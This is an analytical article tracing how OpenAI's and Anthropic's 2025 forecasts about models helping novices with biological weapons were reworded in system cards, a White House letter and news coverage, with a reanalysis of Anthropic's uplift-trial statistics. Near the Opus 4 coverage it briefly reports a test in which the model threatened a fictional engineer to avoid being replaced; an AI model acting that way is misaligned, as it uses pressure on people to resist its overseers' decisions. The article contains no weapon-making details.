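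OpenAI had also changed its framework between the two cards. "High" now referred to a model's capability, but OpenAI copied the old phrase "high risk threshold" into the new card. Risk depends on safeguards as well as capability, so a very capable model with good safeguards may carry little risk. Nearly everyone who wrote about OpenAI's forecast in June blurred the two as well.

The forecast is also hard to prove wrong because OpenAI never gave a date. It wrote "in the near future" in February and April, then referred to "upcoming" models in June, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the timeline had slipped.

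### Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a system card and in a letter to the White House

Anthropic published its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* on February 24. The company judged the model "sufficiently far away from the ASL-3 capability thresholds" and kept its ordinary ASL-2 safeguards, but saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

The judgement about the current model drew on an uplift trial that Anthropic ran with its own staff and with outside participants from a firm called Sepal. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans.

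| Participants | Average score, internet only | Average score, internet and unmitigated Claude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Sepal | 24% | 50% | 2.1 |
| Anthropic staff | 27% | 57% | 2.1 |

In its analysis, Anthropic judged the risk acceptable if uplift was no more than 2.8 times, and expected significant additional risk at 5 times or more. Since the groups without the model scored 24% and 27%, an uplift of 2.8 times would have required average scores of about 67% and 76% with it. An uplift of 5 times was impossible, because it would have required scores above 100%. Anthropic had also decided in advance that an average of 80% would indicate ASL-3 capability, and both groups with the model scored well below that. One employee scored 91%, but Anthropic reported that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in reality.

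Other results were less reassuring. One test had the model work through a long series of virology tasks by itself. Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would rule out ASL-3 capability and one above 80% would point to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%. "Sufficiently far away" was Anthropic's judgement of mixed evidence, and a more cautious company might have described it differently.

Ten days after the system card came out, Anthropic (2025) responded to a White House Office of Science and Technology Policy request for comments on a national AI Action Plan. The company wrote that its newest model "demonstrates concerning improvements in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development", citing the system card in a footnote.

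The card partly supports the sentence, and the words "aspects of" limit its claim. But an official who read only the letter would not have learned that the uplift was limited, that every plan contained critical errors, that the testers had removed the model's safeguards, or that Anthropic considered the model far enough from the threshold to release it under its ordinary protections.

The evidence for "improvements" is also weaker than the word suggests. According to the card, Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed about as well as its predecessor, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the uplift trial, which came closest to measuring real help. The two also did equally well on virology questions and on a set of 33 questions about biological weapons. The newer model did slightly better on a test of laboratory skills, and Deloitte's experts sometimes found its answers more accurate. Anthropic concluded overall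 that the model gave better advice on key steps and made fewer mistakes.

Anthropic added that exercises with the American and British AI safety institutes had validated these insights. The footnote cites the company's June 2024 announcement of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That announcement may show that the partnership existed, but it cannot show what the institutes found in a model released eight months later.

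| Version | How sure? | Who is helped? | With what? | Known or new? | Safeguards? | Now or later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February, repeated in April | "On the cusp" | Novices | Creating threats | Known | Not stated | "Near future" |
| Anthropic, card, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Found some uplift, but limited | Novices | Writing a plan, compared with the internet | Omitted | Without | Now |
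| Anthropic, card, on the next model | "Substantial probability" that it "may" need ASL-3 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining weapons, and deploying them | Omitted | The forecast is about needing them | Next model |
| Anthropic, letter | "Demonstrates" | Omitted | "Aspects of" weapons development | Omitted | Omitted | Now |

Anthropic's lobbying text was therefore stronger than its technical text, mostly because of what it left out. In the card, the company was fairly relaxed about the current model and worried about the next one. In the letter, it applied that worry to the current model and replaced the forecast about its own next model with a general prediction of dramatic advances across the field over two to four years, including in areas that bear on biological weapons. Among the retellings from these months, this may be the clearest case of a warning about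 a future model becoming a warning about the current one, and the developer was retelling its own statement.

Anthropic wanted the government to keep its AI Safety Institute, build up its own tests of powerful models and give the testers classified computers. The card's forecast would have supported that request at least as well, because a company that expects its next model to need much stronger safeguards has a good argument for government testing, whatever its present model can do.

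There is also evidence that the concern was sincere. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) opens with a message that chief executive Dario Amodei received in mid-February, days before the release. Senior safety staff were worried that without the right safeguards the model could help people create bioweapons. If that account is right, "concerning" described how people inside the company felt, and the card's calm conclusion came after an argument that its readers could not see.

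Anthropic wrote more cautiously for the general public than it had for the White House. Its post about the same research, *Strategic Warning for AI Risk*, mentioned "some amount of uplift to novices" and immediately added that even the best plan had critical mistakes.

The press picked up the letter's version. eWeek's *Anthropic Warns White House* changed "concerning" improvements to "disturbing" ones. In June, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025), also in eWeek, called them "alarming". Both articles still limited the claim to aspects of weapons development. Each change of adjective was small, but by June the wording was two steps removed from the letter, which was itself one step removed from the test results.

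### OpenAI's post of June 18

On June 18, OpenAI presented its forecast to the general public in a post that mostly describes safeguards. In one sentence, the company says it expects upcoming models to reach the High level in biology. The sentences journalists needed to explain the forecast were less clear than the forecast itself.

OpenAI wrote in the main text that the abilities behind progress in biology could be misused to "help people with minimal expertise to recreate biological threats", or to help highly skilled people create bioweapons. In a footnote, it described a High model as one that could give "novice actors with basic relevant training" real help in making a biological or chemical threat.

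The post's main text and its footnote each give only part of the framework's definition. In the main text, "recreate" makes clear that the threat is a known one, but "minimal expertise" describes a novice more loosely than the footnote does. The footnote describes the training correctly but omits "known", which is in the framework's definition, and "counterfactual", which conveys the comparison with other tools. A reporter had to open the framework to find the full definition.

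The sentence about minimal expertise has no date either. It concerns abilities that already help scientists, and OpenAI discussed upcoming models only in the next paragraph. Anyone who quoted the sentence alone could easily have taken it as a statement about ChatGPT in June 2025.

### From Axios to Fortune and SiliconANGLE

Several of the articles that followed relied on *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, a short piece by the American news site Axios, which had interviewed two OpenAI executives. "Imminent" was Axios' own word. Further down, the article reported that OpenAI had given no exact timeframe. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, had said only that OpenAI expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach High. His forecast proved right four weeks later, when the company launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High.

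Axios opened by describing a higher level of risk in the creation of biological weapons, "especially by those who don't really understand what they're doing". A few lines later, under the label "Reality check", it clarified that OpenAI was not necessarily predicting new types of bioweapons, and that the concern was about models "without mitigations", meaning without safeguards. Heidecke explained that the world had not yet reached the "novel, completely unknown creation of biothreats" and that OpenAI was "more worried about replicating things that experts already are very familiar with".

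In the same paragraph, Axios wrongly explained novice uplift as help for "those without a background in biology". OpenAI's definition, in a footnote to its post, requires basic relevant training, though the post's main text was closer to Axios's wording.

The next morning Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, retold the story for the business magazine Fortune. She kept the phrase about mitigations and quoted Heidecke's remark about known threats. But the article describes the people who would benefit as having "no scientific background" in the summary at the top, "little to no scientific expertise" in the first sentence, and "limited scientific knowledge" further down. Only the last description is close to OpenAI's definition, and a hurried reader is most likely to see the summary.

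That summary also refers to OpenAI's "highest risk tier", but Critical is above High on OpenAI's scale. The mistake seems to have developed in steps. OpenAI wrote about High capability, Axios about a "high level of risk" under the company's framework, and Nolan about a "high-risk classification", which the summary then changed to the highest. OpenAI had helped to start this by writing "high risk threshold" in its April card and "high-risk launches" in the June footnote.

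By changing "capability" to "risk," the headlines also left out the safeguards. Readers told that a model is highly capable can still ask what the company will do about it, but "higher risk" sounds as though the safeguards have already failed. OpenAI's position was that it would not release a model with High capability until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risk.

By the evening of June 19, the business technology site SiliconANGLE had published *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025), which follows the order and much of the wording of Nolan's Fortune article. The described harm became more severe across the three articles. In the Axios article, novices could do "potentially dangerous things". In Nolan's, they could create dangerous weapons, and in SiliconANGLE's, lethal weapons.

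Heidecke's best-known remark also changed meaning as it was retold. He had told Axios that 99% accuracy would not be enough and that "we basically need, like, near perfection", referring to the systems that detect and block harmful use of a released model. Nolan introduced the quotation as a point about "highly accurate testing systems". SiliconANGLE then said that the only way to reduce the risk was to assess new models more accurately before release. These retellings applied Heidecke's standard to the testing of models instead of the safeguards, so their readers learned less about the safeguards than he had told Axios.

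One retelling was more reassuring than its source. SiliconANGLE wrote that OpenAI "isn't worried" about completely unknown weapons. Heidecke had said "not yet", which left open the possibility of worry later, and that the company was more worried about known weapons.

### eWeek, BGR and Futurism

Other journalists worked from the post itself. Jackson quoted the main text, including the phrase "minimal expertise", and immediately afterwards the footnote's definition of High. She also reported that OpenAI would not release a model until it was satisfied that it had reduced the risk. Her account is the most complete of these retellings. Its headline keeps "next" and "may", but it refers to "Bad Actors" without indicating the training they would need, and it omits the safeguards.

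The consumer technology site BGR ran a more startling headline, *Here’s why ChatGPT needs to know how to make bioweapons* (2025). Its present tense suggests that the current product is already learning the skill. The article's first sentence shifts to the future but claims that coming models "will know how to make bioweapons or novel biothreats", whereas OpenAI had forecast only that novices would get meaningful help with biological threats. A few paragraphs later, the article corrects nearly all of the headline's errors, saying that things are not as bad as they sound, quoting most of the footnote, and reporting that o3 is below High.

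Futurism, another technology site, opened with the claim that "OpenAI is bragging" that its forthcoming models may be capable of "building brand-new bioweapons". The article keeps "may" and "forthcoming" but leaves out novices, so the models appear to build the weapons by themselves. It also turns a known threat into a new one. Five paragraphs later, the writer quotes Heidecke to the contrary.

The Futurism writer seems to have misunderstood the correction in Axios. Axios had explained that OpenAI was not necessarily predicting *new types* of bioweapons. Futurism instead wrote that the company did not necessarily think its models could make bioweapons *on their own*. That is true, but it leaves the phrase "brand-new" uncorrected. Futurism had also quoted only the half of OpenAI's sentence about misuse that mentions highly skilled people "creating bioweapons". The other half contains the word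 "recreate", which might have helped the writer avoid the mistake.

In the table below, each row covers only the part of the text named in it. Several articles supplied the missing answers elsewhere.

| Version | How sure? | Who is helped? | With what? | Known or new? | Safeguards? | Now or later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main text on misuse | "Could" | People with minimal expertise, and experts | Recreating threats; for experts, creating weapons | Known for the first group | Omitted here, described at length below | No date |
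| OpenAI, footnote | "Could" | Novices with basic training | Creating threats | Omitted | No release without them | Any model that reaches High |
| Axios, opening | "Will" | Especially people who don't understand what they are doing | Creating weapons | Omitted | Omitted | Upcoming |
| Axios, "Reality check" | OpenAI believes it | People with no background in biology | "Potentially dangerous things" | Known | Without | Soon |
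| Nolan, summary | "Could" | People with no scientific background | Creating dangerous agents | Omitted | Omitted | Next generation |
| SiliconANGLE, opening | "Could" | People with relatively little scientific knowledge | Developing weapons | Omitted | Omitted | Next generation |
| Jackson, headline | "May" | "Bad actors" | Creating weapons | Omitted | Omitted | Next models |
| BGR, headline | Presented as fact | Nobody | Making weapons | Omitted | Omitted | Now |
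| Futurism, opening | "May" | Nobody; the model builds the weapon | Building weapons | New | Omitted | Later |

Most of these writers made clear that the forecast was about the future, and only BGR's headline got this plainly wrong. Apart from OpenAI's footnote, only the "Reality check" row takes account of the safeguards. Leaving them out matters because the condition "without safeguards" makes the forecast a description of work the company needs to do. An amateur would get the predicted help only if OpenAI released the model without protections or if the protections failed.

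Nobody listed in the table asked how much the model's help would add beyond a web search. The post gave reporters little reason to ask, because OpenAI had left that comparison out of its footnote.

### Whether the warnings were advertising

Futurism's verb raises a fair question about OpenAI's motives. A company that announces its next model may be dangerously good at biology is also announcing that the model will be good at biology, and customers and investors may take away the second message. Futurism offered no evidence about OpenAI's motives, but the documents contain some.

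OpenAI begins its post with drug discovery and vaccines. Near the end, it encourages new companies to work on biosecurity and predicts that such services "will pencil out for investors". In the interview with Axios, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the growing capability of the strongest models showed the importance of American leadership in the worldwide AI build-out. Jackson found it "notable" that the post appeared one day after OpenAI accepted a $200 million contract from the US Department of Defense. She did not say how the two might be connected, and the dates alone don't show that they are.

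Anthropic's letter is open to the same suspicion. One page before the sentence about concerning improvements, Anthropic called Claude 3.7 Sonnet by many benchmarks "the most powerful and capable commercially-available AI system in the world". It also asked for more federal purchases of AI. A reputation for caution may help sales too, as Bloomberg Law's headline about an "ethical" alternative implies. A few months later, Fortune's *Anthropic red team pushes AI models into the danger zone* (2025) made a similar point about the company's internal team of about 15 testers, whose work, according to the headline, burnishes its reputation for safety. One tester wanted to show that AI agents were better at simulated cyberattacks than many security professionals realised, and he argued that defenders therefore needed to use the same tools. He may well be right, but his argument also gives defenders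 a reason to buy the company's product.

The main evidence that the warnings were more than marketing is that OpenAI tied them to restrictions on its own products. The OpenAI post says that reaching High could mean a delayed release, limits on who may use the model, and missing features, "even if it disappoints users". It also says that ChatGPT will withhold detailed laboratory instructions from the general public, which will annoy some honest biologists. A company that wanted only admiration could have issued the warnings without the restrictions. The first "on the cusp" warning is also odd as marketing, because it appears on page 17 of a technical document, three pages before OpenAI reports that its best model scored 28% where scientists scored 42%.

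The charge is plausible about emphasis but weak as an explanation of the whole. The difference between Anthropic's card and its letter gives a rough idea of how much a company's interest can change its wording. In the letter, where Anthropic was asking for something, it added an unfavourable adjective and dropped four or five qualifications, but it did not invent a capability. In these months the press invented one, making entirely new biological threats, in the opening sentences of articles by BGR and by Futurism, the site that accused OpenAI of bragging.

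### The case for warning early

OpenAI said it spoke before it was sure because it did not think it "acceptable to wait and see" whether a biological attack happens before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. Conclusive proof was also slow to obtain, and the company was still investing in laboratory studies of how well novices do on harmless stand-in tasks. It had already put early versions of its safeguards into o3, which did not strictly need them, and used the experience to fix problems in its human review.

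The stronger reason is that some precautions take time and depend on people outside the company. In the February card, OpenAI urged better physical security for materials that could contribute to a threat. In June it also called for screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and for detecting new pathogens earlier, and it pointed out that other developers might not take the same precautions.

Suppose suppliers need 12 months to tighten their checks, and a developer sees signs in February that a model due in August may help novices. If the developer warns them in February, the checks will be ready six months after the model. If it waits until August to be certain, they will be ready a full year after. If the model turns out to be harmless, the suppliers will have tightened their checks earlier than necessary, but the tighter checks will still hinder attackers who never use AI. Acting on the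 warning has so little downside that the developer does not need to be very sure before giving it.

When a company says "soon" three times in four months without giving a date, critics cannot check the forecast and readers have a reason to stop taking the warnings seriously. Headlines about imminent bioweapons probably make this worse. A developer could reduce the problem by naming a date or a model and giving a rough probability.

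Anthropic's forecast was easier to check than OpenAI's because it concerned the company's own decision. Anthropic had said that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards, and in May it released Claude Opus 4 under them, calling this "a precautionary decision". The forecast had visibly come true. OpenAI had instead forecast an ability its models would have. When it treated ChatGPT agent as High in July, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence of that ability, so the launch could not settle whether its models had really been on the cusp in February.

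## Claude Opus 4, May 2025: a risk that could not be ruled out

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3, which it had never used for a released model, and kept Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. It called the use of ASL-3 "precautionary and provisional". It had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold for ASL-3, but clearly ruling out the risk was no longer possible "in the way it was for every previous model". Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the new protections if further study showed that the model fell short.

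The hedge was near the top of the announcement, and most reporters repeated it. The stronger versions of the story came mainly from an interview that the company's chief scientist gave to TIME.

### A decision that came before the results

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a technical report released with the model, describes how the company reached the decision. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Anthropic resolved to apply the stronger safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards working before they were needed, and it expected to learn from early mistakes.

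The ASL-3 label is therefore weaker evidence about Opus 4 than it seems, since Anthropic would probably have used ASL-3 even if the test results had been somewhat milder. The results still affected the decision. In the same report, Anthropic gives Opus 4's "clearly superior performance" over Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reason it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic also tested Sonnet 4 and concluded that it did not need ASL-3.

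The main new protection against misuse was separate AI systems, called classifiers, that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, nuclear and radiological ones. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. It wrote that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect".

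### The uplift trial

Anthropic's strongest evidence about novices came from repeating the planning trial it had run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this time with 8 to 10 contractors in each group. The control group again had only the internet, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic published these averages in the system card.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
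|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 limit that Anthropic considered acceptable, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" to the limit that the company could not rule out ASL-3.

How close it was depends on what the ± means, which Anthropic did not explain in its account of the trial. Anthropic's edition of the card with corrections up to September 2025 has the same numbers and still does not define the symbol. The ± commonly means one of three things: the standard deviation, which describes how much individual participants differed from one another; the standard error, which describes how much the group's average would typically move if Anthropic repeated the trial with new people; or a 95% margin of error, which is about twice the standard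 error.

The 13-point figure is unlikely to be a standard error, although Anthropic advises researchers to report standard errors when they score models. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of participants, so with nine people, a standard error of 13 points would mean a standard deviation of 39. Because scores must fall between 0% and 100%, a group averaging 25% could vary that much only if most people scored close to zero and two or three scored very high using only the internet.

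For the other two readings, the uncertainty in the ratio is easy to estimate. Take the ± as a standard deviation and assume nine people in each group. Each average then has a standard error of 13 / √9, or about 4.3 points. That is 17% of the control group's score but only 7% of the Opus group's. For two independent averages, the relative errors combine as

√(0.17² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.19

The 95% range for the ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6, calculated by dividing and multiplying 2.53 by e^(1.96 × 0.19), or about 1.44.

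| If the ± means | Range for Opus 4 | Range for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% margin of error | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error (unlikely) | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

These ranges are rough and, with groups this small, probably a little too narrow. But 2.8 falls inside the range for Opus 4 on every reading. Going by this trial alone, the chance that the true ratio was above 2.8 is about one in three on the first two readings. A company with these results can't honestly say that the model is over the limit or that it is safely under it, so "cannot rule out" is a fair description. On the first reading, the range for Sonnet 4 ends below 2.8, which fits Anthropic's decision to clear it, though the company had tested an earlier and probably weaker version.

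Most of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the control group, because its low score is the denominator. If the people with only the internet had averaged 20%, the ratio would have been about 3.2, and at 30% it would have been 2.1. The gap in points is steadier. Opus 4 raised the average score by 38 points, and even if the margins of error are read as 95% intervals, the true gain was between 20 and 56 points. The trial therefore left little doubt that Opus 4 without safeguards helped people write better plans, but it was unclear whether the help was large enough to matter.

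The marking scheme may matter more than the ±. In February, Anthropic had reported a ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Deloitte updated its scheme, that model's ratio fell to 1.53, but Anthropic kept the limit at 2.8. If Opus 4's ratio had shifted in the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5 under the old scheme. Nobody outside the company can check this, but a limit that stays fixed while the marking changes is a weak basis for claiming that a model passed or failed.

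Participants in the trial only produced written plans. Anthropic called such trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, which also involve hands-on skill, materials and persistence. It reported that every participant hit critical failures, and said it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world.

*Indicator Human uplift trials*, published by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, compared seven companies in July 2025 and listed this as the only human uplift trial among them. Its summary correctly described the control group and the removal of the safeguards but omitted the scores.

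### What the other tests added

The rest of the evidence was mixed. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on two long virology tasks, using the same 50% and 80% thresholds as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first, counting the best of five attempts, and 72% on the second. Anthropic said that passing the upper threshold on one task increased its "level of concern".

On 33 questions about biological weapons, however, Opus 4 beat the experts on only 17, short of the threshold of 27. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten them on 18, but Anthropic considered the human marking of this test unreliable, so the one-question drop means little.

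Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model over three days. They noted "substantially increased risk in certain parts" of the process of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped "many actors", though not necessarily all, from succeeding. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

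In the system card, Anthropic distinguishes tests that can show a model is below a threshold from harder tests that can show it is above. It prioritized the first kind for Opus 4. Nobody had set out to prove that the model could help a novice, so the lack of proof is weak evidence that it could not.

### Jared Kaplan's interview with TIME

Perrigo (2025), a TIME correspondent, interviewed Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, before the launch. The word "triggers" in the headline, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, suggests that the model had crossed a line, but the headline does not describe what the model can do. In the more alarming first sentence, Perrigo attributed to Kaplan the claim that the latest AI models "might be capable" of helping aspiring terrorists make biological weapons or create a pandemic.

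Kaplan does not use the plural in any of the remarks Perrigo quotes, so it is probably Perrigo's. Anthropic had just cleared Sonnet 4, which was as new as Opus 4, and its card reported no tests of other companies' models. Otherwise the sentence is close to what Kaplan said. He told Perrigo that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu, and that "basically, our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

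Kaplan probably used "modeling" to mean the calculation that Anthropic uses to estimate real-world risk from test scores, which the system card calls a "probabilistic model". A reader of TIME could not have known that, and may have thought that an experiment had shown something. The card does not say that making a pandemic virus might be possible. Kaplan's mention of a more dangerous flu also blurs the difference between known and new threats, unless he meant a strain that scientists already know. Anthropic's own tests had suggested that Opus 4 was unlikely to give even experts substantial help with novel threats.

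Two paragraphs later, Perrigo quoted Kaplan as saying that Anthropic was "not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", but felt it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Kaplan added that the company could return to ASL-2 if further tests allowed it. His position matched the announcement's, though his wording was looser.

The stronger and weaker versions came from the same person in the same interview. Read strictly, they hardly conflict, since anything a company cannot rule out might be possible. They leave different impressions because "our modeling suggests" sounds like evidence for the danger, while "can't rule it out" describes a limit of the tests. Perrigo put the first before the second and joined them with "Accordingly", as though the safeguards followed from the finding. He then wrote that Anthropic was "not entirely certain" of severe bioweapon risks,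 which suggests that the company was nearly certain, although it gave no probability in its documents.

Kaplan was also imprecise about who would benefit. His example of a novice was Timothy McVeigh, the former soldier who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. McVeigh had no degree, while the example in Anthropic's policy is a science graduate.

TIME described a lower threshold than the one in Anthropic's policy. Perrigo wrote of help with "obtaining, producing or deploying" weapons, while the policy requires help with creating or obtaining them *and* with deploying them. The "or" came from Anthropic, which used it in a footnote to its ASL-3 report and went back to "and" two pages later.

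Perrigo mentioned that the uplift trials used a model without its constraints and compared it with Google and earlier models. He quoted Kaplan's description of Opus 4's performance as "significantly greater". He gave no scores and left out that every plan contained critical failures, though Kaplan may not have told him.

### The article that appeared too early

Some readers saw the story before Anthropic had announced anything. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published online the same day, TIME published its article that morning, withdrew it and restored it at 9:45 Pacific time. Obsolete suspected a time zone mix-up. The restored page is stamped 9:45 Eastern, which fits that explanation, because an article scheduled for 9:45 Eastern instead of Pacific would have appeared three hours early.

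Anthropic put out its announcement shortly before the article returned. Readers of the first version therefore had no announcement or system card to check Kaplan's remarks against. Obsolete's account contains no sign that TIME changed the wording in between, and the remark it repeats about COVID and the flu is the same in the restored article.

Obsolete reported that safety evaluators had "found it may be able to assist novices in building bioweapons". This keeps the "may", but "found" makes the possibility sound like a test result. The line under the headline goes further, calling Opus 4 "a model it classified as risky". The article later quoted the "precautionary and provisional" wording and explained that Anthropic had not settled the question.

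In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's main complaint was that releasing Opus 4 without a full definition broke that promise. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the levels now refer to sets of safeguards. Anthropic added that its current policy defines the capability thresholds for ASL-4, and Obsolete answered that the original promise had also included detailed warning-sign tests. The complaint depends on whether a company has "reached" ASL-3 when it applies the safeguards as a precaution, which the 2023 wording didn't address.

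### Coverage of the launch

The business network CNBC worked from the announcement. Its story, as carried by the Dallas station NBC DFW, says in both the summary and the third paragraph that the decision was a precaution and that Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold. NBC News' *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk* put both points directly under the headline. Neither story told readers what kind of person the model might help, but a reader of either would have understood the decision correctly.

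The financial news service RTTNews overstated Anthropic's safeguards in *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* by calling ASL-3 the company's "highest-tier" protocol. It was the highest Anthropic had ever activated, but ASL-4 is above it. The article also understated the concern by writing that Opus 4 had "not yet demonstrated a need" for the controls. Anthropic's statement was about what the company knew, but this wording makes it sound as if the model had passed the test so far. RTTNews was also careless in quoting Kaplan. CNBC had quoted him saying that on complex tasks a model might "go off the rails", and RTTNews printed a politer sentence about unpredictable behaviour inside quotation marks.

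The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude 4 with new safety measures targeting CBRN misuse* calls the step "precautionary" and attributes it to the model's showing "advanced knowledge of CBRN risks". Anthropic had cited improvements in knowledge and capabilities, but described Opus 4's knowledge of dangerous biology as mixed. The article ends by noting that it was unclear whether the model strictly required ASL-3. Of the launch stories mentioned here, only the one in The Stack, a business technology site, quoted both parts of Deloitte's verdict from the system card, the increased risk and the critical errors.

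Some articles based on TIME's reporting kept its caveats but distorted other details. The American Bazaar wrote that Anthropic had classified Opus 4 as "a level three risk", although level three refers to a set of safeguards, not a measurement of danger. It also reported Kaplan as saying that the model was more likely to be able to advise novices, when he had said that it advised them more effectively. It did keep his remark that the company could not rule the risk out. The headline of Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* goes on to describe AI models creating biological weapons themselves. The article includes Kaplan's doubts, but it describes the people the model guided as "users with no background".

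The blackmail in that headline came from a separate test, in which Opus 4 threatened a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Several outlets reported the two stories together. That may have made the biological claim sound more like something the model had done, although the biological trial measured what people did with the model's help.

One account erred the other way. The opening of *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025), a TechRepublic article, mentioned safeguards against "chemical or nuclear" weapons but not biological weapons, the only kind that Anthropic's new classifiers covered at the time.

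| Version | How sure? | Who is helped? | With what? | Known or new? | Safeguards? | Now or later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, announcement | Not determined; cannot clearly rule out | Omitted | Developing or acquiring weapons | Omitted | Added as a precaution | Now |
| Anthropic, uplift trial | Measured, 2.53 times the control score | Novices | Writing a plan, compared with the internet | Omitted | Without | Now |
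| Kaplan, stronger remark | "Might be possible" | "You" | Trying to make a pandemic virus | Blurred | Omitted | Now |
| Kaplan, weaker remark | "Can't rule it out" | A "novice terrorist" | Making a more destructive weapon | Omitted | The reason for adding them | Now |
| Perrigo, opening | "Might be capable" | Would-be terrorists | Creating weapons or a pandemic | Omitted | Omitted | Now, and for several models |
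| NBC DFW | Not yet determined | Omitted | Developing or acquiring weapons | Omitted | Added as a precaution | Now |
| RTTNews | Need "not yet demonstrated" | Omitted | "Misuse" | Omitted | Added as a precaution | Now |
| The Decoder | Unclear | Omitted | Developing weapons | Omitted | Added as a precaution | Now |
| Obsolete, on TIME's article | "Found it may" | Novices | Building weapons | Omitted | Added | Now |
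| The American Bazaar | Not certain, not ruled out | Novices | Advice on producing weapons | Omitted | Added | Now |

### From "might" to "makes it easier"

The boldest retelling appeared a few days later in a newsletter. In *Anthropic's new AI makes it easier for terrorists to create bioweapons*, Coffey presented the danger as a prediction that had "quickly become a reality". Her source was the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, which had taken Kaplan's quote from TIME. The Center's writer had turned Kaplan's "you could try" into a statement that malicious actors could use Opus 4 to try. Coffey quoted that passage, including Kaplan's phrase "our modeling", below a headline that states the danger as a fact.

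Her headline has some basis. In the trial, people using a version of Claude without safeguards wrote better plans than people without it, and in that narrow sense the model made part of the work easier. But the headline describes a product with safeguards, and the word "create" leaves out all the steps between a flawed plan and a weapon. The headline was three retellings removed from the system card, which contained the finding that might have supported a more careful one.

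Anthropic retold the story that September in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). It still called the decision precautionary and wrote that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 would help people with basic science backgrounds. It described the trial a little more emphatically than in May, writing that participants with Claude had scored much higher and made "substantially fewer critical failures", and that the results showed "clearer warning signs" than a 2023 experiment that had found no significant difference. It left out the earlier statement that every participant had hit critical failures. That statement and the finding of fewer failures can both be true, since a plan with two fatal mistakes is better than a plan with six but would still fail.

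Anthropic also noted there that its own staff debated the size of the risk. It had not confirmed that Opus 4 met the threshold, but it kept the safeguards in place. According to *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty*, a commentary on the company's safety documents, Anthropic later adopted a rule that any model at or above Opus 4's general ability gets ASL-3 safeguards. If that is right, later models carry the ASL-3 label because they are at least as capable as Opus 4, whose own status was unresolved when Anthropic set the precedent.

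## ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, July and August 2025: treated as High capability

Two months after Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a tool that can browse the web, run code and carry out errands such as booking travel. When it launched the agent on July 17, 2025, OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, a level it had forecast in June but had never applied to a model before.

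OpenAI wrote in the system card that "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", and that "we have chosen to take a precautionary approach". This caveat appears in the card's introduction, at the start of its biology chapter, and at the end of OpenAI's short web summary, so a reporter who opened either the card or the summary would have found it quickly.

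In that sentence, OpenAI called severe biological harm "our defined threshold for High capability". This is looser than its framework, which limits the threshold to known threats and compares the model with other tools. OpenAI went back to "known biological threats" much later in the card, when describing how attackers might use the model.

### Small gains over o3

OpenAI wrote that its earlier models were "already on the cusp" and that several recent improvements, though each might look minor, could together carry a model over the threshold. It did not claim that any single test had settled the question. Considering the improvements together is sensible, because a company that asked only whether each model was much better than the last might never reclassify anything, however much its models had improved overall.

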